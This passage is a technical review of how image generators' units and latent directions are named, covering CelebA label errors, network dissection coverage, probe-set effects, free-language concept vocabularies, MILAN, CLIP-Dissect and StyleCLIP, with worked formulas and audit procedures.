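In the third test, two people checked the existing labels for the 12 more consistent attributes. They looked at no fewer than 500 images labelled positive and 500 labelled negative for each attribute, and discussed any disagreement until they settled on an answer. These are the error rates for eight of them:

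| Attribute | Wrong among images labelled positive | Wrong among images labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Glasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

Some of these errors may come from differences in definition or cropping. A labeller has to decide how much stubble makes a goatee, and a necklace may be visible in the full photograph but not in the cropped face that the auditors saw. Still, over half the faces that CelebA labels as having a goatee don't have one by the auditors' standard.

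### What mislabelled examples do to the relevance score

The relevance score ranks style channels by how consistently they deviate in the examples of an attribute, dividing the mean deviation by its spread. Suppose that among truly bald faces one channel has a mean deviation of 2 and a spread of 1, so its score is 2. Now suppose that 43.4% of the examples are mislabelled and that the channel has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 among them. The mean over all examples falls to 0.566 × 2 = 1.13. The spread grows, because the examples now come from two groups with different means:

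$$\theta = \frac{0.566 \times 2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.566 \times 0.434 \times 2^2}} = \frac{1.13}{1.41} \approx 0.80$$

With the error rate for goatees, the score would be 0.61. A stronger channel can't fully compensate, because a larger deviation also widens the gap between the two groups. If a share $e$ of the examples is mislabelled in this way, no channel can score above $\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$, which is 1.14 when $e$ is 43.4%.

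Label errors do the most harm to searches with few examples. With 1,000 examples, the best irrelevant channel would score only about 0.12 by chance, so a relevant channel scoring 0.80 would still stand out. With 30 examples, the best irrelevant channel would score about 0.8, and with 20 about 1, so a score of 0.80 would not distinguish the relevant channel. Fortunately, a person can check 20 or 30 images in a few minutes.

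### Errors that confident examples do not remove

The error rates in CelebA are not the error rates of the examples in *StyleSpace Analysis*. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman used only the generated images that their classifiers scored most strongly. For random errors, this is a good defence. Suppose a truly bald face gets the label "bald" with probability $p_1$, any other face gets it with probability $p_0$, and nothing else about the picture affects the label. An ideal classifier trained on these labels then gives image $x$ the score

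$$P(\text{label} \mid x) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\, P(\text{bald} \mid x)$$

The score rises with the probability that the person is bald whenever $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$. The audit's figures imply that $p_1$ is about 81% and $p_0$ about 1.3%, so the classifier would rank the images in the right order despite the label errors, with bald people at the top. The results for goatees fit this account, since a channel that controls goatees came first in the relevance ranking even though more than half the positive labels were wrong.

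Systematic errors depend on something visible that the classifier can learn. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found that their lipstick classifier recognised lipstick on women but might miss it on men, and that their grey-hair classifier might miss grey hair on women. If the grey-hair classifier's score depends partly on gender, its most confident examples will be mostly men. A channel that controls gender will then deviate consistently in those examples and rank highly for grey hair.

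Stricter selection can make this worse, because it keeps the clearest examples of whatever the classifier measures, including its biases. Suppose the classifier's scores are normally distributed and a researcher keeps the top 1,000 of 500,000 images. Their scores average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a gender channel has a correlation of only 0.3 with the score, its average in the selected images will shift by almost one standard deviation.

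Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman dealt with part of this problem. To measure side effects, they used the change in a classifier's score after an edit rather than its yes-or-no answer, because the score still fell when they reduced the lipstick on a man. They also inspected the highly ranked channels by eye, but neither step corrects the choice of examples.

The same kind of bias can mix two attributes in a fitted direction. Take a generator that keeps age and glasses completely separate, with one direction in its latent space that changes only age and another, at right angles to it, that changes only glasses. Let $a$ and $g$ be a code's positions along these directions, and suppose the age classifier treats glasses as a sign of age:

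$$\text{age score} = a + 0.5\,g$$

The normal of a boundary fitted to these scores has a cosine of 0.89 with the true age direction and 0.45 with the glasses direction. Moving a face along this normal therefore shifts it about half as far towards wearing glasses as towards old age. The shift towards glasses comes entirely from the classifier, although it looks like entanglement in the generator.

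A perfect classifier could produce the same cosine if the generator drew glasses mainly on older faces. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could use one of the known glasses channels to add glasses to faces, then compare how the classifier's age scores and people's age estimates change. If the scores rise and the estimates don't, the error is in the classifier.

Subtracting the glasses normal from the age normal corrects the age direction in this example because the glasses labels are accurate. If the glasses classifier also responded to wrinkles, the subtraction would remove some real ageing as well.

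### Entangled attributes or badly defined labels?

The search of StyleSpace found no single channel for ten of the 26 attributes, which Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman explain mainly by entanglement. Another possible reason, suggested by the audit, is that some of the labels may not identify one definite thing. The audit's two annotators disagreed on an average of 278 images in 1,000 for the ten attributes without a channel, compared with 98 for the 16 attributes with one. The difference was smaller for the duplicate pairs, which averaged 0.19 for attributes without a channel and 0.12 for those with one, on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance.

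The best evidence for this hypothesis comes from arched eyebrows. The relevance score missed the channel that controls them. The two annotators disagreed about whether eyebrows were arched in 406 of 1,000 images, so the examples may have been too inconsistent for the score to work.

The label "high cheekbones" failed in both studies. The two new annotators agreed on it no better than chance, but CelebA's own labels matched in 93% of the duplicate pairs. The labelling company seems to have followed a rule that the new annotators didn't know. It may have marked cheeks raised by a smile, since high cheekbones and smiling are correlated in the portraits used to train the generator. If so, the channel that best fits the label would be the one for smiling, and anyone who wanted to control bone structure would reject it.

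Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, provide weak support. They trained classifiers on CelebA and applied them to many photographs of each of 293 people. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if a person always gets the same answer and 100 if the answers are evenly split. It averaged 0.5 for a big nose but 47.8 for high cheekbones, although bone structure doesn't change between photographs. However, it was 60.1 for glasses within single videos, where people seldom put them on or take them off, so some of the variation must come from unstable classifiers.

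Other attributes don't fit the hypothesis. The annotators disagreed about wavy hair on 299 images, yet it has several channels. Youth has no channel, although its labels are fairly consistent in the duplicate pairs. Label disagreement and the lack of a channel may also have a common cause, since an attribute that depends on many features is hard for people to agree on and hard for one channel to control. To test the hypothesis, researchers could label the same generated faces under two precise definitions of high cheekbones, one for bone structure and one for raised cheeks, and run the search on each set of labels.

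### How to audit a set of labels

Auditors have to check the labels on the generated images used to name the units, because labels that are accurate on photographs may not be as accurate on generated images. The CelebA study provides most of a workable procedure.

1. **Define the concept.** Write down the difficult cases first, such as glasses worn on the head. Allow the answer "not visible", which Wu, Bezold and colleagues had to add for faces partly hidden by a microphone.
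2. **Relabel a random sample.** Take 500 images that the classifier labels positive and 500 that it labels negative. Two people label them without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's. With 500 images, an error rate of 43% has a margin of about four percentage points either way. For a segmenter, they outline the concept by hand and compute its IoU separately for each class.
3. **Report errors separately for positives and negatives.** With the audit's error rates and 3% of faces labelled bald, only 1.7% of all the "bald" labels are wrong, which conceals that 43.4% of the positive ones are. Splitting the errors further, for example between men and women, would reveal biases like those of the lipstick classifier.
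4. **Repeat the naming with a second label network.** Keep the names on which both networks agree, and have people look at the rest.

If the sample contains too many errors, somebody has to correct the full set. Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, reduce that work by ranking images for review. They train a classifier on the labels, compute the probability it assigns to each existing label of an image it has not seen in training, and put the images with the least probable labels first. They estimate that more than 30,000 CelebA images have at least one wrong label.

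This figure is probably too low by the auditors' standard, which would make the necklace label wrong for about 23,000 images and the earring label wrong for about 20,000. The method also tends to miss systematic errors, because a classifier that has learned a bias assigns high probability to the biased labels. The ranking is therefore useful for correcting labels but can't replace the random sample.

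The errors a second network can reveal depend on which network is chosen. *Deep Grouping Model for Unified Perceptual Parsing* (2020) describes a segmenter that could replace UPerNet, but that segmenter also learned from Broden+. If the two networks disagreed about a unit, at least one of them would be wrong. Agreement would make it unlikely that the name was a quirk of one network, but both could still be repeating a mistake by the person who labelled ADE20K. Ruling that out requires a network trained on other people's labels.

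## Checking what the label set leaves out

Even a segmenter that never makes a mistake can only use the names on its list. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the naming of a unit as a search for the best match in a finite concept set $C$. They show that sampling error can mislead this search only so far. For IoU, the chosen concept $\hat c$ satisfies the following with probability at least $1-\delta$:

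$$\mathrm{IoU}(u,\hat c)\;\ge\;\max_{c\in C}\mathrm{IoU}(u,c)\;-\;2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples in which the unit, the concept or both are on. The guarantee compares the chosen name with the best name on the list, so it holds even if every name on the list is wrong for the unit. A second result in the paper, about sets of candidate names, assumes that the right concept is on the list. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) calls dissection's need for a comprehensive concept set a strong assumption.

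According to the formula, lengthening the list from 336 concepts to 3,360 widens the margin of sampling error by only about 11% at 95% confidence. Most of the added effort goes into training a segmenter to recognise the extra concepts.

A unit can lack a name because it follows no pattern that people would recognise, or because its pattern is missing from the list of concepts. The concept may also be on the list but have too low an IoU with the unit, for instance because the segmenter outlines it badly. A count of unnamed units doesn't distinguish between these cases.

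Searches that start from an attribute leave out more, because they look only for channels that control an attribute on the list. In their main test of StyleSpace, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman inspected at most 780 of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps, leaving at least 87% unexamined.

### What people saw in 512 units

The human check of the living-room generator, which found few wrong names, is also the best evidence on what a label set misses. Bau and colleagues counted people as agreeing on a unit if at least half of the labels they gave it were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The full results for layer4 follow.

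| Result | Units | Share of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a word, and dissection gave the same word | 104 | 20% |
| People agreed, and dissection gave a different word that raters accepted | 45 | 9% |
| People agreed, and dissection gave a word that raters rejected | 5 | 1% |
| People agreed, but dissection had no confident label | 47 | 9% |
| People did not agree on a word | 311 | 61% |

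The figure of 45 is based on the assumption that raters accepted all 104 matching labels. This assumption is safe because they accepted the human word for all 201 units on which people agreed.

Dissection thus gave no confident name to 47 of the 201 units that people could describe (23%). One of the 47 is active on white letterbox bars, the stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures. People see the pattern at once, but the segmenter has no label for it. The bars presumably come from the training photographs, not from living rooms themselves, so a list of household objects would be unlikely to include them. Somebody inspecting a generator would also want to find this kind of flaw in its training set.

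Bau and colleagues attribute only some of the 47 misses to missing concepts, but don't say how many. Checking whether each unit's agreed word is on the list would give that number. If "fireplace" is on the list and a fireplace unit still has no label, a longer list won't help with that unit.

The size of the gap also depends on the layer. In an earlier check on the classifier AlexNet, Bau and colleagues took the units that people could interpret and asked raters whether each label described the unit's images.

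| AlexNet layer | Units people could interpret | Human labels judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The gap between human and dissection labels is 45 percentage points in the first layer and 20 in the last. The first layer responds to simple patterns, and the list had too few colours and textures to describe most of them. A generator, by contrast, produces edges and textures in its last layers, so its label set may miss more there than in layer4, the only layer where people checked the names.

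### The 311 units without an agreed word

A unit can fail the test even when people agree on what it shows, so the 61% of the layer that failed isn't necessarily meaningless. Each unit received about seven labels on average, so typically four people had to choose the same word. If three people write "sofa", three write "couch" and one writes "settee", the unit fails unless somebody merges the synonyms.

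One or two words may also be too few to describe a unit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which collected longer descriptions, describes a classifier neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Asked for one or two words, some people would write "grass" and others "animals", and both would be partly right. Another neuron in that study responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, which no single word covers.

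Some of the 311 units probably have no meaning that a person could state. Training rewards the generator for realistic images, and a unit can help by making small corrections to many different things. The published counts can't distinguish such units from those with synonyms, complex patterns or several meanings.

A matching test would be better than counting identical words. One person describes a unit, and a second person uses the description to choose which of two sets of images belongs to it. Someone given "couch" or "settee" would choose correctly, while someone given an uninformative description would be right half the time. The other set should come from a similar unit, because even a vague description like "furniture" would be enough to distinguish a sofa unit from a window unit.

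The 311 units may also include some with confident labels from dissection. Bau and colleagues don't report how many, but 65 units in this layer match "sofa" alone.

### Sofa or ceiling?

One of the five rejected names belongs to the unit that people labelled "sofa" from its 20 strongest images and dissection labelled "ceiling" from all 1,000. Both labels can be right, because the unit could reach its highest values on sofas and still be on more often, at lower values, on ceilings. IoU doesn't measure that difference in strength. The people may have seen only a small share of the positions where the unit is on. Suppose it is on at 1% of positions, which is 640 positions in 1,000 images with 64 positions each. If it is on at five positions in each of the 20 strongest images, those images account for 100 of the 640, and the people never saw the other 84%.

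*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) generates descriptions of classifier neurons. These descriptions usually fitted the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Colours stayed more consistent than objects. This is partly because some objects are rare. If only one image in 1,000 contains a particular object, most of the top 1% must show something else, so even a neuron that responds only to that object would look inconsistent.

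La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations of classifier units into several ranges and searched for a label for each range. The kind of label changed with the range. They warn that units may look uninterpretable at their highest activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse. Whether a unit goes unnamed therefore depends on the activation threshold as well as the list of available labels.

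The 20 strongest images are good evidence of what a unit does at its extreme but not of what it usually does, so people should also see images from the middle of its active range. Switching off the disputed unit (ablation) and counting the lost sofa and ceiling pixels separately could show which name matters more.

### Different probe images, different names

A neuron's name can also change with the images researchers use for the test. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected a scene classifier twice, using labelled photographs from ADE20K and from Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that had a strong match in both tests, 60 received very different names according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

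A neuron could in principle respond to both pool tables and horses, with only one of the two showing up in each image collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons strongly matched both of their names. They suspect that the mismatches come from differences between the collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

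They also fitted concept vectors, directions in the classifier's feature space that separate images with a concept from images without it. For 32 fairly common concepts, the ADE20K and Pascal vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.078, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. Yet each vector recognised its concept well within its own collection. The low similarity is a reason not to treat either vector as *the* direction for "box" or "ceiling". But the two vectors may still agree about most images, because quite different directions can sort the same images in much the same way when features are correlated. Testing the ADE20K vector on Pascal images, and the reverse, would measure the disagreement directly.

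These results all come from classifiers, and only some of them should carry over to generators. Researchers have to choose photographs to probe a classifier, and a poor choice can misrepresent what it normally receives. A generator produces its own images. If researchers draw the latent codes at random, as in dissection, the probe images match the generator's output distribution exactly, and a mismatch like the one between the two sets of bedrooms can't arise. The problem returns if they select the images, for example by class or by classifier score. Liu and colleagues found that most units in one generator layer matched different concepts in different groups of images.

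The dependence on labels should carry over fully. A segmenter trained on Pascal would label different classes from one trained on ADE20K, and it would have learned even the shared classes from different pictures. Directions in a latent space should also be sensitive to the choice of examples, especially when researchers fit them to photographs converted into latent codes. Fitting the age boundary twice, with classifiers trained on two unrelated collections of faces, would show how sensitive they are.

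### How many concepts can people use?

A longer list of concepts captures more, but someone has to read the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts appeared in an image and then predict the classifier's output from a weighted list of those concepts.

| Concepts shown | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
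|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| None, only example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Performance on the recognition task did not drop sharply at 32, the largest number they tested, and the bigger drop came between 8 and 16. The limit rests mainly on a separate question about preferences, where 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64.

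This part concerns people rather than networks, so it should apply to generators. But it describes a limit on how many concepts a person can handle at once, not on how many a search should consider. A researcher can score units against 1,800 concepts and show a user the dozen that matter for the picture on the screen. Cutting the label set to 32 names would make the output easier to read, but it would do so by leaving most of the units unnamed.

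### Objects that the generator leaves out

A generator may have no "person" unit because it hardly ever draws people, rather than because of the label set. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested for objects missing from a generator's output by running the segmenter on 10,000 training photographs and 10,000 generated images. They then compared the average number of pixels that each of 336 object classes covered in the two sets.

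A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and one trained on living rooms left out coffee tables and ottomans. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator underrepresents people rather than fountains. In most cases the generator produced a plausible scene without the missing objects instead of drawing them badly, so looking at the generated images alone doesn't reveal the problem.

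Bau and colleagues summarise the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_t\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the mean pixel counts per class in the generated and training images, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariances, which measure how much the counts vary and which classes appear together. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The distance between two random samples of real bedrooms was 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance is about four times the sampling noise.

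The comparison uses the same segmenter as dissection, so it also misses anything outside the segmenter's label set. If the living-room generator had dropped every letterbox bar, there would have been no "letterbox" class to show the deficit. The segmenter may also recognise generated objects less reliably than photographed ones, which would make some classes look scarcer than they are.

A second test in the same paper doesn't need a list of classes. It takes a real photograph and searches for a layer output from which the generator's later layers can rebuild it. Those layers probably can't produce whatever is missing from the rebuilt picture. For churches, some architectural styles disappeared even where the building kept its overall shape, and the segmenter's list has no class for style. The search recovers generated images almost perfectly, which Bau and colleagues take as evidence that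 a failure on a photograph comes from the generator and not the search. The search could still be the cause, because it starts from the estimate of a network trained on generated images and favours outputs close to that estimate. A photograph may need an output too far away for the search to find. A person also has to compare the pictures one pair at a time.

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bohacek, Fel and colleagues replaced the list of classes with 32,000 visual features that a network had learned without concept labels. They compared how strongly these features appeared in 10,000 real images and in images that four diffusion models generated from the same captions. All four models failed to reproduce the plain white space on documents, which a list of objects would be unlikely to include. Bohacek and colleagues point out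 that their method also has gaps, because it misses any concept that the underlying image network represents poorly.

### Estimating coverage

The number of named units mixes the properties of the generator with those of the list. A better estimate would report three quantities for each layer: the share of units that the segmenter names, the share that people can describe, and the overlap. The living-room check comes close, but its published results leave two cells empty:

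| | People agree on a word | People do not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection has a confident label | 154 | not reported | not reported |
| Dissection has no confident label | 47 | not reported | not reported |
| Total | 201 | 311 | 512 |

People could describe 39% of the units, and dissection named 77% of those. Dissection could have named anywhere from 30% of all units, if it named none of the 311 that people couldn't describe, to 91%, if it named them all.

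The following procedure would fill in the table.

1. **Choose the units at random.** Use a whole layer or a random sample, never the best-looking units. With 200 units, the margin of error on each share is at most about seven percentage points either way.
2. **Name them with the segmenter.** State the label set, the threshold and the cut-off, and count units rather than concepts. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng suggest repeating the naming on 100 random resamples of the probe images to see how often the same name wins. This exposes unstable names, though every resample still uses the same list.
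3. **Have people describe the same units.** Show them images from the whole active range, not just the strongest 20, and hide the segmenter's names. Merge synonyms, or use the matching test. The next section discusses how to collect longer descriptions.
4. **Fill in all four cells.** Have raters check the names in the top row, including those for units on which people disagreed. For each unit that only people could describe, look up their word in the label set. If it is absent, the list is too short; if it is present, the segmenter or the scoring failed.
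5. **Measure how much of each unit its name explains.** Report $p$, the share of the unit's "on" area that lies on the named concept, which La Rosa and colleagues call "activation coverage". If it is only 20% for a "lamp" unit, counting that unit as fully explained would overstate the coverage.

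## Collecting labels in free language

A longer label set still contains only the concepts somebody thought to include. The alternative is to show people how an image changes and let them describe the change in their own words. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, did this for directions in a latent space and then found a separate direction for each word people had used. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. It takes a scene class as well as a latent code, so the same code can produce a kitchen or a lake.

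### Directions that hold a layer still

A random direction usually changes layout, objects and colours all at once, which makes the change hard to describe. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked for directions that change the output of one chosen layer as little as possible. BigGAN feeds the latent code into several layers, so a direction can leave one layer almost untouched and still alter the picture. For a latent code $z$, a scene class $y$ and the first $\ell$ layers of the generator, $G_\ell$, a layer-selective direction is

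$$d = \arg\min_{\lVert d\rVert = 1} \lVert G_\ell(z+d,\,y) - G_\ell(z,\,y)\rVert^2$$

The researchers started with the last layer and worked back towards the first, keeping each new direction at right angles to those for later layers. Because different layers control different levels of detail, this produces a varied set of directions.

They found 20 directions for each of 64 random codes, or 1,280 in total. They moved each code six units along its direction in four scene classes: cottage, kitchen, lake and medina (an outdoor market). An online worker described the difference between the images from before and after each move. At six cents each, the 5,120 descriptions cost about $300. One worker wrote that a cottage scene had gained snow, an electric blue sky and eerie dark clouds, and looked colder. A script reduced this to the terms "snow", "sky", "electric", "blue", "eerie", "dark", "cloud"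 and "cold". If a worker wrote "less green", the script assigned "green" to the opposite direction.

The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once and 122 appeared in all four classes. Among the 152 terms that people used more than 20 times, only 32% named objects, so a list of objects would miss the rest. Another 48% named attributes such as "warmer", and 20% concerned geometry, such as the camera angle.

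To check whether layer-selective directions were worth the effort, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten descriptions for each of 600 such directions. They did the same for 600 random directions and 600 from GANSpace, the unsupervised method.

| Directions | Different words | Different three-word sequences | Overlap in wording (BLEU) | Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 22,938 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
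| GANSpace | 2,975 | 26,466 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 31,307 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

A larger vocabulary could just mean that people disagreed more about what they saw. The scores in the last column, which come from using a language model to compare the meanings of descriptions of the same direction, are evidence against that. But the layer-selective directions scored only slightly higher than random directions, and random directions scored higher than GANSpace. The larger vocabulary is therefore the clearer advantage of the layer-selective directions.

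### Splitting a description into words

If people describe a direction as "snow, blue", nobody knows which part of it adds the snow. Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the directions for the individual words add up to the direction people saw. They then use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to find the word directions that best fit all the descriptions:

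$$\hat E = \arg\min_{E}\; \lVert WE - D\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert E\rVert_F^2 = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction that somebody described. The matching row of $W$ has a 1 for each word in the description and a 0 for every other word. Each row of $\hat E$ is then the direction for one word. The penalty $\lambda$ was 100.

For a two-word example, take a latent space with only two numbers, where the first adds snow and the second makes the picture bluer. Suppose 200 descriptions mention both "snow" and "blue", all for the direction (1, 1), and another 100 mention only "blue", for the direction (0, 1). (Real layer-selective directions have length 1, which would only complicate the arithmetic.) The average direction for "snow" is (1, 1), which adds as much blue as snow. The regression uses these two matrices:

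$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}200 & 200\\ 200 & 300\end{pmatrix} \qquad W^\top D = \begin{pmatrix}200 & 200\\ 200 & 300\end{pmatrix}$$

Without a penalty, the regression correctly gives (1, 0) for "snow" and (0, 1) for "blue". It estimates what "blue" contributes from the blue-only descriptions and subtracts that from the rest. With a penalty of 100, the direction for "snow" is (0.5, 0.25), which still contains half as much blue as snow. With the same penalty and a tenth as many descriptions, it would be about (0.14, 0.13).

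The penalty keeps a few odd descriptions from producing an extreme direction, but it also leaves rare words mixed with the words that accompany them. Most words were rare. Only 178 of the 1,166 distinct terms in the cottage descriptions appeared at least five times.

### Can other people recognise the words?

New participants saw a starting image and four altered versions of it. One version used the direction for a given word, such as "snow", and the others used directions for other words. The participants chose the version they thought matched the word. Five people answered for each of three new latent codes, giving 15 answers per word.

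Schwettmann and colleagues ran this test in three forms. They first applied the directions to new images from the scene class the descriptions came from, then to images from other scene classes. Finally, they averaged the directions for two words and asked people to find the image that showed both. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
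| New images, same class | 60% | 76% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| New scene class | 37% | 39% | 43% | 37% | 39% |
| Two words combined | 40% | 44% | 51% | 41% | 44% |

The paper states that people recognised the concept in a new scene class "a majority of the time", but on average only 39% of their answers were correct. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a change, they recognised it in about 19% of cases in a new class, compared with 55% in the same class.

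The 44% for combined words is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three wrong answers contained one of the two words, so a person who recognised only one word could narrow the choice to two images and guess right half the time. But averaging two directions applies each word at half strength, which makes both harder to see.

Accuracy also differed by type of word. For the 20 most frequent words in each class, people were right 79% of the time for attributes, 64% for objects and 47% for geometry. In kitchens, everybody recognised "blue", "red" and "brown", but only 13% of answers were right for "wall". Every kitchen has walls, so workers who wrote "wall" may have meant that the wall had moved or changed colour.

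Yet a linear classifier could distinguish images altered with the "wall" direction from images altered with other directions 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction seems to have a fairly consistent effect that people wouldn't call "wall". Testing whether a direction has a consistent effect therefore can't replace testing whether people agree with its label.

The method also worked on a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, where people chose the right image about 61% of the time for barns and 62% for lakes.

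### Is there one direction for "red"?

Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that adding word directions is a simplification, because "red" means a different colour in "red hair" than in "red brick". If the two reds need different directions, the regression produces a compromise between them.

Within a scene class, the assumption seems to work reasonably well. People recognised pairs of words about as often when the two had never appeared in the same description as when they had. One such pair, "purple" and "people", produced a purple market full of people. Subtraction can also work, as when removing "winter" from a scene turned it into spring.

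The fall from 66% to 39% suggests that many words don't have one direction that works in every scene. A generator might add lamps to brighten a kitchen but strengthen the sunlight to brighten a cottage. Some of the fall has a simpler cause, since a word such as "appliances" makes no sense at a lake. People did better with words that workers had used for both classes, though some of those words also failed.

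A direct test would be to add a column to $W$ for each common pair of words, such as "red" and "brick", to give the pair its own correction. Researchers would fit the model to some of the descriptions and use it to predict the directions that the rest describe. If the extra columns improved the predictions, the directions for "red" and "brick" would not simply add.

### Training a network to write the description

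Hiring people to describe the units of every new generator takes time, even if each description costs only a few cents. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, which trains a network to describe units. The training data cover about 20,000 units in seven networks, including 8,736 in two BigGANs. Three people described each unit after seeing the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted.

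MILAN learns two probabilities from these data. The first, $p(d \mid X)$, is the probability that a person would write description $d$ for a set of highlighted images $X$. The second, $p(d)$, is the probability that a person would write it for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid X) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 3% for these images and 1% for units in general, and "dog noses" has probabilities of 2% and 0.01%. The scores are −2.59 and −2.07, so MILAN selects "dog noses" even though "animals" is more probable for these images.

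MILAN's developers tested it on generators, again using BERTScore to measure how close its descriptions were in meaning to human ones. When MILAN was trained on other units of the same BigGAN, it scored 0.49 for the network trained on ImageNet and 0.52 for the one trained on scenes. When it was trained only on classifiers, it scored 0.34 on BigGAN units, so training on classifiers is a poor substitute for training on descriptions of generator units.

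These scores are higher than the agreement among people, which was 0.26 and 0.24 for the two BigGANs, but they don't mean that MILAN is more accurate than people. MILAN may score higher because it writes what a typical person would write, which can be closer to each person's description than those descriptions are to one another. For example, people described one unit as "top of a building or bus", "bus ceilings" and "variations of bus and train aisles".

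In the human descriptions for the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, adjectives rise from 8% of the words for the first annotated layer to 23% for the last. This fits the dissection results for Progressive GAN, in which later layers matched colours, edges and materials.

### Naming and searching with CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks that score how well an image matches a text. One converts the image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the text. They learned to produce similar lists for matching images and texts by training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

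*CLIP-Dissect* names a unit with the word whose CLIP scores best follow the unit's activity across a set of probe images. Researchers record the unit's average activity on each image and have CLIP score the same images against every word on a list. The list, usually 20,000 common English words, is still a label set, but anyone can extend it by typing in another word.

The method's developers tested it on classifiers, not generators. Raters judged the names a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The output units of a classifier provide a stricter test because their correct names are known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, the names given to these units averaged 0.42 when chosen from a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 from a list of 20,000, and 0.97 from a list of the correct class names.

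Applying the method to a generator would be straightforward, because CLIP can score generated images too. *CLIP-Dissect* correctly named 22 of 59 output units for bird species using probe images that included no birds. Naming concepts absent from the probe images is useful for a classifier, which may later receive a photograph of a heron. It would be a weakness for a generator, because "heron" is the wrong name for any unit of a generator that never produces herons.

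Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, search in the other direction: a user types a phrase, and the method finds the style channels that produce it. They tested it on StyleGAN2 generators of faces, cars and dogs. They first subtract CLIP's numbers for a neutral text, such as "a car", from those for the target, such as "a sports car". The result, $\Delta t$, is the desired change in CLIP's terms. They then lower and raise each style channel $c$ by five standard deviations in 100 images and compute $\Delta i_c$, the resulting change in CLIP's numbers for the image. The relevance of the channel is

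$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over the 100 images. The formula assumes that a change in the text and the matching change in the image point the same way in CLIP's space. The edit uses only channels whose relevance exceeds a threshold. Measuring all the channels takes about four hours, after which the method can compute a direction for any new phrase almost at once.

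$R_c$ measures the effect of changing a channel, unlike the relevance score from *StyleSpace Analysis*. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the edits by Patashnik and colleagues looked very similar to those from StyleSpace, though the evidence consists of example pictures. Their method does not need a classifier for each attribute.

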